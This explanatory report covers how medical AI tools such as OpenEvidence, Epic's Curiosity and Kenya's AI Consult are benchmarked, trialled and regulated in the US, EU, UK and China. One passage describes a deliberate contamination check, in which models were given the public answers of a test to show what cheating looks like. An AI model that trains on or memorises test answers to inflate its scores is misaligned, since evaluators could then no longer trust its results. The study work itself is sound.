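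The systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, which a flag for harmful content could easily miss. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Four clinical tools that answer from medical sources had the lowest error rates, and as a group they did better than the four best general models. Their recommendations also changed less when irrelevant details of a case changed.

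| | *Nature Medicine* real queries | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | NYU clinicians' queries to a GPT chatbot | Doctors' queries to OpenEvidence | Stanford requests for specialist advice |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API | API, with a smaller browser test |
| Who judged | 12 doctors | 149 doctors, matched by specialty | AI grader using specialists' ratings |
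| Companies' part | None | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors | Companies granted API access |
| Questions public? | Samples only | Yes | Some |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

The source of the questions may explain the disagreement. Adam Rodman, a doctor and AI researcher who worked on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as drug doses, and a general model for difficult cases. If many doctors do the same, the NYU queries would suit general models, while the questions used by Feng and colleagues would suit OpenEvidence.

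This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed badly on it in the NYU study, but the doctors in the other study preferred its answers on HealthBench questions and gave it a 14.1-point lead on accuracy. The two teams drew different samples and tested different versions. They also measured different things, since a specialist can prefer a reply that misses items on a checklist.

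The way researchers access a product may also affect its score. Wu and colleagues typed about a tenth of their cases into clinical products by hand, and wherever they had both results, the browser version scored lower than the API version. They ran the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the API tests in May and June, so updates could explain the difference. If the access route explains it instead, the NYU study's results are closer to what doctors see on the web page, while the API studies measure what the underlying system can do. Researchers could test this by sending the same questions by both routes on the same day.

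A vendor that controls access to its API can favour testers whose methods it expects to suit its product. Published comparisons would then tend to overstate the product's performance, even if every researcher were honest. Companies also choose which findings to advertise. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) promoted NOHARM's companion study of doctors with a headline about how many of them had chosen its product over other chatbots. A product's popularity does not show that it is safe, and Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools the doctors chose were associated with better performance.

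### Secret questions and public evidence

Testers who publish their questions let developers train on them, but keeping the questions secret prevents anyone else from checking the test. The NYU team kept its questions secret, while Feng and colleagues released all 620 of theirs, with every answer and rating. Those questions will become less useful as a test once new models have trained on them.

When test data are published, a company can answer its critics with evidence. Earlier in 2026, a paper in *Nature Health* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for the public, underestimated 52% of cases that needed emergency care. OpenAI reran the test on the published data. According to Kucharski, it found that the underestimates it examined came from two scenarios, about 85% of them from just one. The original test also required a multiple-choice answer after a single message. When OpenAI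 let the model respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of those cases. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but a university group in Australia made a similar argument. UpToDate and OpenEvidence can't do the same with the NYU queries.

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues compromised by publishing some of their cases and keeping the rest private. Scores on the two sets were closely correlated (0.95), so outsiders can inspect the public cases and have some confidence that the private ones are similar. To see what cheating would look like, the team gave two models the public cases and answers. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the main test showed this pattern.

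A tester who uses an API has to send even private questions to the company's computers. Wu and colleagues asked the clinical vendors for connections that would not store the cases, but they had to trust the companies to comply.

A hospital can build a private test from its own records, as NYU Langone did with ReMedE. Such a test would show how a product handles local patients and writing habits, which matters more to the hospital than a national ranking. Few small hospitals have the staff to build one. A hospital that also develops its own model would be evaluating a competitor's product, so it would help if another institution supervised the comparison.

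### Testing Curiosity inside Epic's network

Epic's customers have more access to Curiosity than the NYU team had to OpenEvidence. Researchers at health systems that contribute to Cosmos can run the model in Epic's virtual laboratory. The 20 organisations validating it before its planned release in March 2027 can check its calibration against the known outcomes of their own patients.

A test at 20 sites could still miss a serious problem. If Curiosity's risk estimates were badly wrong at one health system in ten, a random sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of including none of the affected systems. Volunteer sites are unlikely to be a random sample, because they probably have more data scientists than the average Epic customer, and perhaps tidier records.

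Yale has tested Curiosity on 3,000 patients, though it is not an outsider, because its researchers helped write the original Curiosity paper. That is enough patients to test the model on common outcomes but not on rare ones. If 450 of the patients returned to hospital and the model's true AUROC were 0.77, the measured AUROC would usually be within about 0.03 of that. But at the rate in Epic's own test, only about nine of the 3,000 would receive a first diagnosis of alcohol use disorder within two years, and the measured AUROC could easily be wrong by 0.18.

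External validation, which means testing a model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data, is also difficult because an organisation generally has to supply data to Cosmos before it can use Curiosity. The best substitute would be to test the model on patients treated after its training data end, since it can't have learned their outcomes. Epic could go further by letting a hospital outside the network run the model on its own records. Publishing every site's results, including the bad ones, would be easier for Epic and would give later customers most of the information they need.

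### Independent laboratories

An assurance laboratory would test products for hospitals that can't do it themselves. The Coalition for Health AI, a US association of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of such laboratories and drafted rules for certifying them in 2024. A laboratory could hold private questions and records from several hospitals, test each product through its web page and its API, and repeat the test after every major update. This would remove most of the grounds for the OpenEvidence dispute, because neither the company nor a rival developer would choose the questions.

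No such laboratory carried out any of the three comparisons, and a network of them would need money and expertise. The hospitals best able to run these laboratories are large academic centres, many of which build their own models, as NYU Langone does. If vendors paid for the tests, as OpenEvidence paid the doctors in Feng and colleagues' study, a laboratory might hesitate to fail a good customer. Public funding, or a fee that every vendor pays regardless of the result, would reduce that pressure.

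Testing by a central laboratory would work better for OpenEvidence than for Curiosity. OpenEvidence is an answer service, so one careful test could serve every hospital, but each hospital would still have to check Curiosity's predictions against its own patients.

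## Whether clinical trials keep up with the models

A randomised trial can establish what people do with a product's answers and whether patients get better, which a laboratory or a panel of doctors can't do by rating the answers. The trial assigns the tool at random, so the groups should be alike in other ways, and a clear difference in results probably comes from the tool. But a trial takes time, and a company may replace the model before the results are out.

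### From a right answer to a right decision

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, named conditions that might explain them, and chose one of five responses, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or whatever they would normally use, which was usually a search engine.

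When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants they did so in about 69%, and at most about a third of participants' final answers included one. The models often lacked information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read in detail, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were barely able to pick out the correct ones.

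People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The choice of care did not differ significantly between them, and about 43% of all those choices were right.

Tests without human users did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the team had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

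The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024.

### Trials in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed real patients at 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private chain in Kenya. The trial tested AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, typed their notes as usual. The tool checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

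The team randomised 103 officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient might apply it to the next. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so the team allowed for 1.5 times as many patients as individual randomisation would need.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, including one with 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other.

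The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5%, about the size of the fall in the adjusted figures, would have taken more than 30,000 patients on the same assumptions. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Serious harms are even harder to study because they are rarer. The trial recorded only 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and detecting a modest difference in those would take more than 100,000 patients.

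Measures of the officers' work did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. An earlier study of almost the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the general dilemma: a change in notes is easier to trace to the model than a change in death rates, but death rates matter more.

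The trial also measured how officers responded to advice, which no benchmark could have done. Experts considered only 4.2% of 1,000 red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, yet officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and ignored 23.2%.

Trials of ambient scribes are easier to run, because record software already logs how long doctors spend on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe. Compared with doctors who had no scribe, Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5%, while DAX users showed no significant change. According to HealthDay, doctors saved 41 seconds a note with Nabla and 18 seconds without a scribe, a difference of 23 seconds. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the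 saving may have been larger in those visits. Doctors also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

Users' own estimates of time saved are less reliable. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes an uncontrolled pilot in which most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but logs showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, only two of 13 studies of how scribes affect workload and burnout were randomised.

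### Who can run a trial

Companies can run trials on their own products with their own users. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at Google, randomised 5,960 people through Google's health app in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others got one that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Afterwards, 73.8% of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the other group.

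Few hospitals could recruit so many people so easily, but most of those people never used the chatbot, and the analysis covers only 802. The team also excluded some conversations, including those that were empty or not about health, which left 46% of conversations with the guided chatbot and 37% of those with the basic one. What people type depends partly on the chatbot they get, so these exclusions may have made the groups less alike. Nobody was assigned to prepare without a chatbot, and people who feel prepared are not necessarily healthier.

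Hospitals have the patients and can track their outcomes. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports Duke's randomised trial of its own record-search tool. A registry entry copied by Veeva describes a university hospital that randomly assigns discharges to a summary drafted by a model running on the hospital's own computers or one written by hand. A committee that doesn't know how each summary was produced then judges whether it is safe. This blinding is a good safeguard when a hospital tests a system it has chosen or built.

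University researchers can be independent of both, but they often lack access to the product and to patients. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the university's departments led the study by Bean and colleagues. The researchers used the models through APIs and paid volunteers £2.25 each to consider invented cases.

| Trial | Who ran or funded it | Main outcome | Data collection ended | Results appeared |
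|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public using chatbots | Oxford and partners | Naming the condition and choosing care | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Two scribes | UCLA's Department of Medicine and others | Time spent on notes | January 2025 | November 2025 |
| AI Consult | Gates Foundation | Treatment failure | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Visit preparation | Google | Feeling prepared | May 2026 | October 2026 |

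The Kenyan trial involved all three kinds of institution. Penda supplied the clinics, and researchers in Kenya and Britain led the study. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold Penda stock options. Outside doctors judged the outcomes without knowing whether a patient's clinical officer had used the tool, which helped guard against bias.

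Detecting rare harms would require a similar partnership on a larger scale. OpenEvidence handles enough encounters to include such harms, but hospitals hold the records of what happened to the patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman objected that nobody expects a reference work to do so. His objection seems reasonable for looking up a dose, but a product that suggests treatment for a particular patient is closer to AI Consult than to a textbook.

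### How far the evidence lags behind

AI Consult used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. In the month the journal accepted the trial, Feng and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.5. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured how common such delays are. In PubMed, they found 11,628 papers on generative language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. By their definition, only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Most of those were observational studies, and 84 were randomised trials.

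Models built for medicine, including Meditron and MedGemma, made up only 1.6% of all model mentions, so most of this research, including any trials, is about general commercial and open models.

The researchers define evaluation lag as the number of quarters between a paper's publication and the latest release in any model family it names. A paper from the second quarter of 2026 that names two families, one last updated in the first quarter of 2024 and the other in the last quarter of 2025, has a lag of two quarters. If it named only the older family, the lag would be nine. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in mid-2026.

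Some of that rise is automatic, because a discontinued family gets one quarter older every quarter. To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept studying the 2023 mix of families. The lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92. It actually grew by 0.329, so the share of the drift that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was

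1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%

Randomised trials were further behind current models than most other research. The median trial tested a model family last updated seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for preprints. Of the 58 trials that named a model family that could be dated, 36 (62%) tested a discontinued one. The other 22 had almost the same lag as other kinds of study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials are out of date mainly because researchers choose old models, not because trials take a long time.

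Their measure can't really separate the two explanations. For a model family still in development, it uses the latest release before publication, even if the researchers tested an older version. A two-year trial of an early Gemini model and a one-week test of the newest one would have the same lag if they were published in the same quarter. Slow trials could therefore hardly have stood out among the 22. A team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new but took two years to publish would also count as having tested a discontinued family.

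The dates of the Kenyan trial suggest that reporting is a large part of the delay. Enrolling the patients took 12 weeks, and another 46 weeks passed before the journal accepted the paper. Posting results before peer review would shorten that wait. Other trials are designed to run for years. Syfrah, a website that copies registry entries, lists a planned trial of AI advice for 1,000 intensive-care patients that started in January 2026 and still had 39 months to run. Unless the investigators can change the model, it will be more than three years old when the trial ends.

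The map also relies on titles and abstracts, which gave enough information to calculate a lag for only about half the papers. Half of the randomised trials that named a model in the title or abstract gave no version there, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues treat these trials' evidence as impossible to attribute to a particular version. Some of those trials may give the version in the full text. The Kenyan trial's abstract doesn't mention GPT-4o, but its methods section specifies the release and settings.

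### Designs that let the model change

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could treat the model as a replaceable part. A clinic would then test a rule, such as giving officers advice from the newest version that has passed its checks. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu propose a similar approach in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025). The system would keep adapting during the trial while investigators monitor it continuously.

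A trial that pools results from several versions of a tool is relevant to a hospital that will keep updating its software, but the average can hide a bad version. Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without the tool, 1.4% with the first version and 2.4% with the second. If equal numbers of patients get each version, the average with the tool is 1.9%, which looks like a slight benefit even though the second version, now in use, is harmful. Investigators need to record the version used for every patient and report the results for each version separately, which leaves fewer patients in each analysis.

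Staged rollouts suit hospitals that intend to give everyone a tool anyway. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes how the Wisconsin health system randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports less exhaustion and a saving of about 22 minutes a day on documentation. However, if the vendor updates the scribe halfway through such a rollout, clinicians in the last wave never use the old version, and once they start, there is no group without the scribe left for comparison.

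A continuous randomised comparison avoids that problem by always having some clinicians use the previous version or no tool. The closest design in medicine is the platform trial. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that such a trial centres on a disease and tests new treatments as they become available. A hospital could similarly keep one trial open and add each new version of a model to it.

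Trials become statistically harder as versions accumulate. If five useless versions are tested independently and each has a 5% chance of looking effective, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Successive versions may also differ only slightly, and detecting half the difference takes roughly four times as many patients. For rare outcomes, most hospitals could not finish comparing two versions before a third was released.

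A hospital can reserve randomised comparisons for the changes that matter most. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends routine monitoring to determine when a new formal evaluation is needed. For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests starting with a silent trial, in which a model runs on live cases but staff don't act on its output. A limited release with criteria for stopping can follow. A silent trial may reveal dangerous advice without risk to patients, but it can't measure how clinicians would respond to the advice.

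### What carries over to the next version

For models that flag patients at high risk, researchers can reuse part of an old trial. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, start with the patients whom the new version flags. If the old version flagged some of them too, the old trial already measured how much similar patients benefit from the treatment. With c as the share flagged by both versions,

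effect = c × (effect in patients both versions flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new version flags)

A trial of an updated model can reuse data from patients the earlier model also flagged, so it needs to recruit mainly patients flagged only by the new one. In a simulated trial of extra breast scans, 46.6% of the women flagged by the newer model had also been flagged by its predecessor. Reusing their data cut the number of new participants from 20,392 to 10,889 and saved about $2.85 million. The overlap with a model trained to predict breast density instead of cancer was only 2.5%.

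This approach works only if both trials have similar patients, the same treatment and the same outcome, and if clinicians follow the model's recommendations, which the Kenyan officers often didn't do. The formula also leaves out patients whom only the old version flagged, who may lose a treatment that was helping them.

This approach could work for Curiosity once a hospital sets a threshold for action. However, Curiosity's simulations are random, so even two runs of the same version may flag different patients. The approach is harder to apply to OpenEvidence or AI Consult, because two versions will seldom write identical advice and someone would have to decide which differences matter.

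Bean and colleagues suggest that newer models will score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that the gains will reach users. An old result with users may therefore not be a minimum for newer models. In their study, Llama 3 named a relevant condition more often than Command R+ when working alone (99.2% against 90.8%), but slightly less often in conversations with people (67.0% against 73.2%). The difference in conversations could be chance, but Llama 3's larger lead when working alone clearly did not carry over.

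Findings about the setting should remain valid longer than error rates. If officers ignore alerts, a more accurate model will help only if it also leads them to pay attention. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an accurate eye-screening system that failed in Thai clinics because of poor lighting and slow internet connections. A better model alone might not have fixed these problems.

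*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of software that finds suitable trials for patients, treats any substantive change to the model, the prompts or the search method as a new version that needs local testing before clinical use. That testing doesn't always have to be another randomised trial. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes measuring, among other things, how much of its earlier knowledge a model keeps after each modification. A hospital could do something similar by re-running stored cases, as Stanford does for ChatEHR's automated tasks, and asking doctors to review every recommendation that changes. The old trial is still a reasonable guide if few recommendations change and none of the changes affects treatment, but the hospital needs a new comparison if many change.

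Agweyu and colleagues plan to release de-identified notes, the tool's advice and patients' outcomes within a year of publication, so that anyone can run a newer model on the same cases. But the outcomes will reflect the treatment each patient received. If the newer model recommends a different antibiotic, nobody will be able to tell from the data whether the patient would have recovered faster on it.

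## What regulators require and which products fall outside

Whether a company must produce clinical evidence before it sells a model depends on whether the product is legally a medical device. That depends on the product's intended use, so the same model can be a device in one product and ordinary software in another. It makes little difference how the model was trained or whether a company or a university developed it.

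In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, treating or preventing a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges intent largely from the maker's claims in labels, advertisements and instructions.

### One model in three products

Suppose a company builds one language model into three products, and each processes the chart of the man with pneumonia.

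The first product summarises his chart for a doctor. Under US law, most software for keeping records or running a hospital is not a medical device. The FDA has also treated some clinical documentation tools as administrative, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The summary tool therefore probably needs no authorisation. It could still do harm: Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, describes an FDA concern from 2024 that a tool for summarising consultations could invent a diagnosis nobody had discussed.

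The second product lists likely diagnoses and suggests an antibiotic. That is a medical purpose, so the product is a device unless it qualifies for an exemption for clinical decision support (software that helps health professionals decide on care).

The third product tells the man at home whether his cough needs urgent attention. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so this product is a device if the company markets it for judging urgency. A general chatbot can answer the same question without being a device, because its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis. OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health was not intended for diagnosis or treatment when it launched the service in January 2026.

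| Use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a chart for a doctor | Usually not a device | A device if the maker intends the summary to guide treatment |
| Suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor | Exempt if it meets four conditions | A device that needs outside certification |
| Advising a patient about symptoms | A device if marketed for that purpose | A device, usually needing outside certification |
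| A general chatbot answering the same patient | Outside the rules | Outside the rules unless the maker gives it a medical purpose |

A prediction model's regulatory status can also change with its use. Forecasting how many beds a hospital will need is administrative, as is Lang1's task of predicting which claims an insurer will deny. Using a readmission score to decide how to treat a particular patient is much closer to a medical purpose, even if the score comes from the same model.

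### The US exemption for decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
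- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads a chest X-ray fails the first condition, but one that reads the radiologist's written report may pass. A few separate blood pressure readings are generally acceptable as input, while a continuous stream from a monitor is not.

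OpenEvidence appears well suited to the fourth condition because its answers cite papers that a doctor can open. The condition concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if doctors seldom open the papers.

Curiosity is a harder case because a doctor cannot trace its predicted risks to any source. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed papers. Covington points out that the agency hasn't explained how this applies to proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. The exemption therefore seems to suit products that answer from published literature better than it suits models trained on patient records.

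### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The agency now says it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The same policy covers some risk scores.

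Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The product is still legally a device, but the regulator chooses not to apply the rules to it. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that this lets the FDA start applying the rules later.

One of the FDA's examples of software that doesn't need its review is a tool that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. The agency doesn't specify at what point between 24 hours and several years a prediction stops needing review. Curiosity's predictions of heart attacks over one and three years are towards the exempt end of that range. A warning of sepsis within eight hours looks much more like the time-critical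 software that the FDA still regards as a device.

Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise device companies, agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The revised guidance removes the prospect of FDA review for some of these tools and adds no other check.

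The guidance also contains no new policy on chatbots or symptom checkers for patients, the products that have spread fastest. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a reform to promote AI, but the document doesn't mention AI.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

Official and company accounts conflict over whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. In a MedTech Dive article published after mid-August 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department said that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Two months earlier, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

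The public record helps to explain the conflict. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, dates the FDA's clearance of UpDoc V1.0 to 23 December 2025. The June announcement might refer to a later clearance that the FDA had not yet published. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. One part of the software talks with the patient and collects blood sugar readings, symptoms and missed doses. A separate part calculates the next dose using rules and limits that a clinician has set.

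The FDA's record doesn't mention any language model, although UpDoc's technology reportedly used several in 2024, including GPT-4. The health department may therefore count only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function itself. Either way, the FDA has not cleared a language model to choose a diagnosis or treatment on its own.

Fixed dosing rules prevent the model from inventing a dose, but it can still pass on the wrong facts. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 140 and the model records 240, a correct formula will produce a dangerous dose.

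UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc's comparison was an older insulin-dose calculator. Clearance took 85 days and required no clinical testing of the product, so FDA clearance does not guarantee that a product has been tested in a trial. A randomised trial at Stanford had, however, previously tested related voice software.

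Other generative products are at earlier stages. The FDA has given two tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports "breakthrough" status, which can speed up a review but does not permit sales. A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real use of products that lack authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

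### Disclosure rules for tools inside record software

Hospitals have had another source of information about some unregulated tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and US hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical blog, developers that supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about it since January 2025, including who paid for it, what data it learned from, how they validated it and its known risks. Developers have also had to manage those risks.

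In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping these disclosures, often called model cards, along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model cards. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the disclosure duty applies until then.

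ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed the change. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. That objection is persuasive, because a doctor seeing a patient is not the right person to review a validation study. ONC's claim about investment is hard to assess, because the $1.55 billion the health department expects the whole rule to save covers far more than model cards.

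A model card was only the developer's own account, so it could not provide assurance by itself, but it gave a hospital a written claim to check against its own patients' data. Model cards covered only tools supplied with certified record software, so a doctor using OpenEvidence's website never had one. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic has little bargaining power with Epic.

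Nonalgorithmic contrasts the rule with Medicare's pilot of AI for deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment. Records released after a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not (22 of every 38), which nobody outside the programme could have known without the government's records.

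### The European Union

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but the regulation has no general exemption for decision support that a doctor can check. Under its Rule 11, the class of a software product depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

| Class | Typical software | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
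| I | Medical software outside the groups below | Usually the maker alone |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | A notified body |
| IIb | The same, where an error could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | A notified body |
| III | The same, where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body, with the strictest review |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to certify devices. A tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors normally needs approval from one, unless a hospital makes the tool for its own use and meets the conditions for an exemption.

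Some language-model products have passed this process. Prof. Valmed, a German service that answers doctors' questions from a curated collection of medical documents, received a CE mark in 2025 as a class IIb device. A CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. For this class, the maker needs a certified quality system, a risk analysis, and a clinical evaluation showing that the product is safe and performs as claimed. The evaluation need not include a randomised trial. EU law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for class III devices and implants, so a doctor can infer from the CE mark that someone reviewed the evidence, but the mark doesn't give her access to it.

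The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk and adds a second set of duties for their makers. Makers will have to document how they chose and checked their training data, keep automatic logs and enable human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

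Another part of the AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models medical products are built on. Since August 2025, developers releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. US federal law has no equivalent requirement. The EU summary would not reveal whether the data included a particular exam question.

### The United Kingdom and China

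Great Britain still uses device rules derived from older EU law, under which much medical software is in class I and its maker declares that it complies. British rules can nevertheless cover more products than American ones. Under guidance NHS England issued in April 2025, a scribe that only transcribes speech is probably not a device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably is. In the United States, the same summarising scribe could count as administrative software.

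In China, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on its input as well as its purpose. A 2021 guideline from the national device regulator covers software that analyses data from medical devices, such as scans. It excludes software that works only from patients' descriptions of their symptoms or from the written conclusions of test reports. A text-based chatbot could therefore fall outside the device rules, while a new kind of AI that helps doctors interpret scans would be in class III, the strictest. Separate 2022 rules on online care forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

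### What regulators ask for, and why language models fit badly

Once a product is a device, its maker has broadly similar duties in all these places.

| Duty | What the maker must do | Why a language model makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | Follow documented procedures for design, testing and complaints | Another company may have built and trained the underlying model |
| Clinical evidence | Show that the product is safe and works for its intended use | Users can ask almost anything and get a different answer each time |
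| Change control | Assess every change and seek approval for significant ones | The model may change every few weeks, sometimes without the maker's knowledge |
| Incident reports | Tell the regulator about serious harm | Users may not recognise a wrong answer or know which version gave it |

In the United States, a maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. In the EU, the usual limit is 15 days for a serious incident, or 10 for a death. These duties apply only to devices, so if an exempt product gives a doctor a dangerous answer, device law doesn't require the company to report it or warn other users.

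Even when a language model is regulated as a medical device, it is hard to say what counts as a malfunction. An infusion pump that delivers ten times the set dose has clearly failed, but a model that omits one important diagnosis from a list of five may be working as well as it ever does.

The most basic difficulty with generative devices is testing them. A conventional device with a few inputs can be tested on a representative sample of cases, but the FDA has acknowledged that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

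The FDA set out possible solutions on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is not guidance, does not change policy and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

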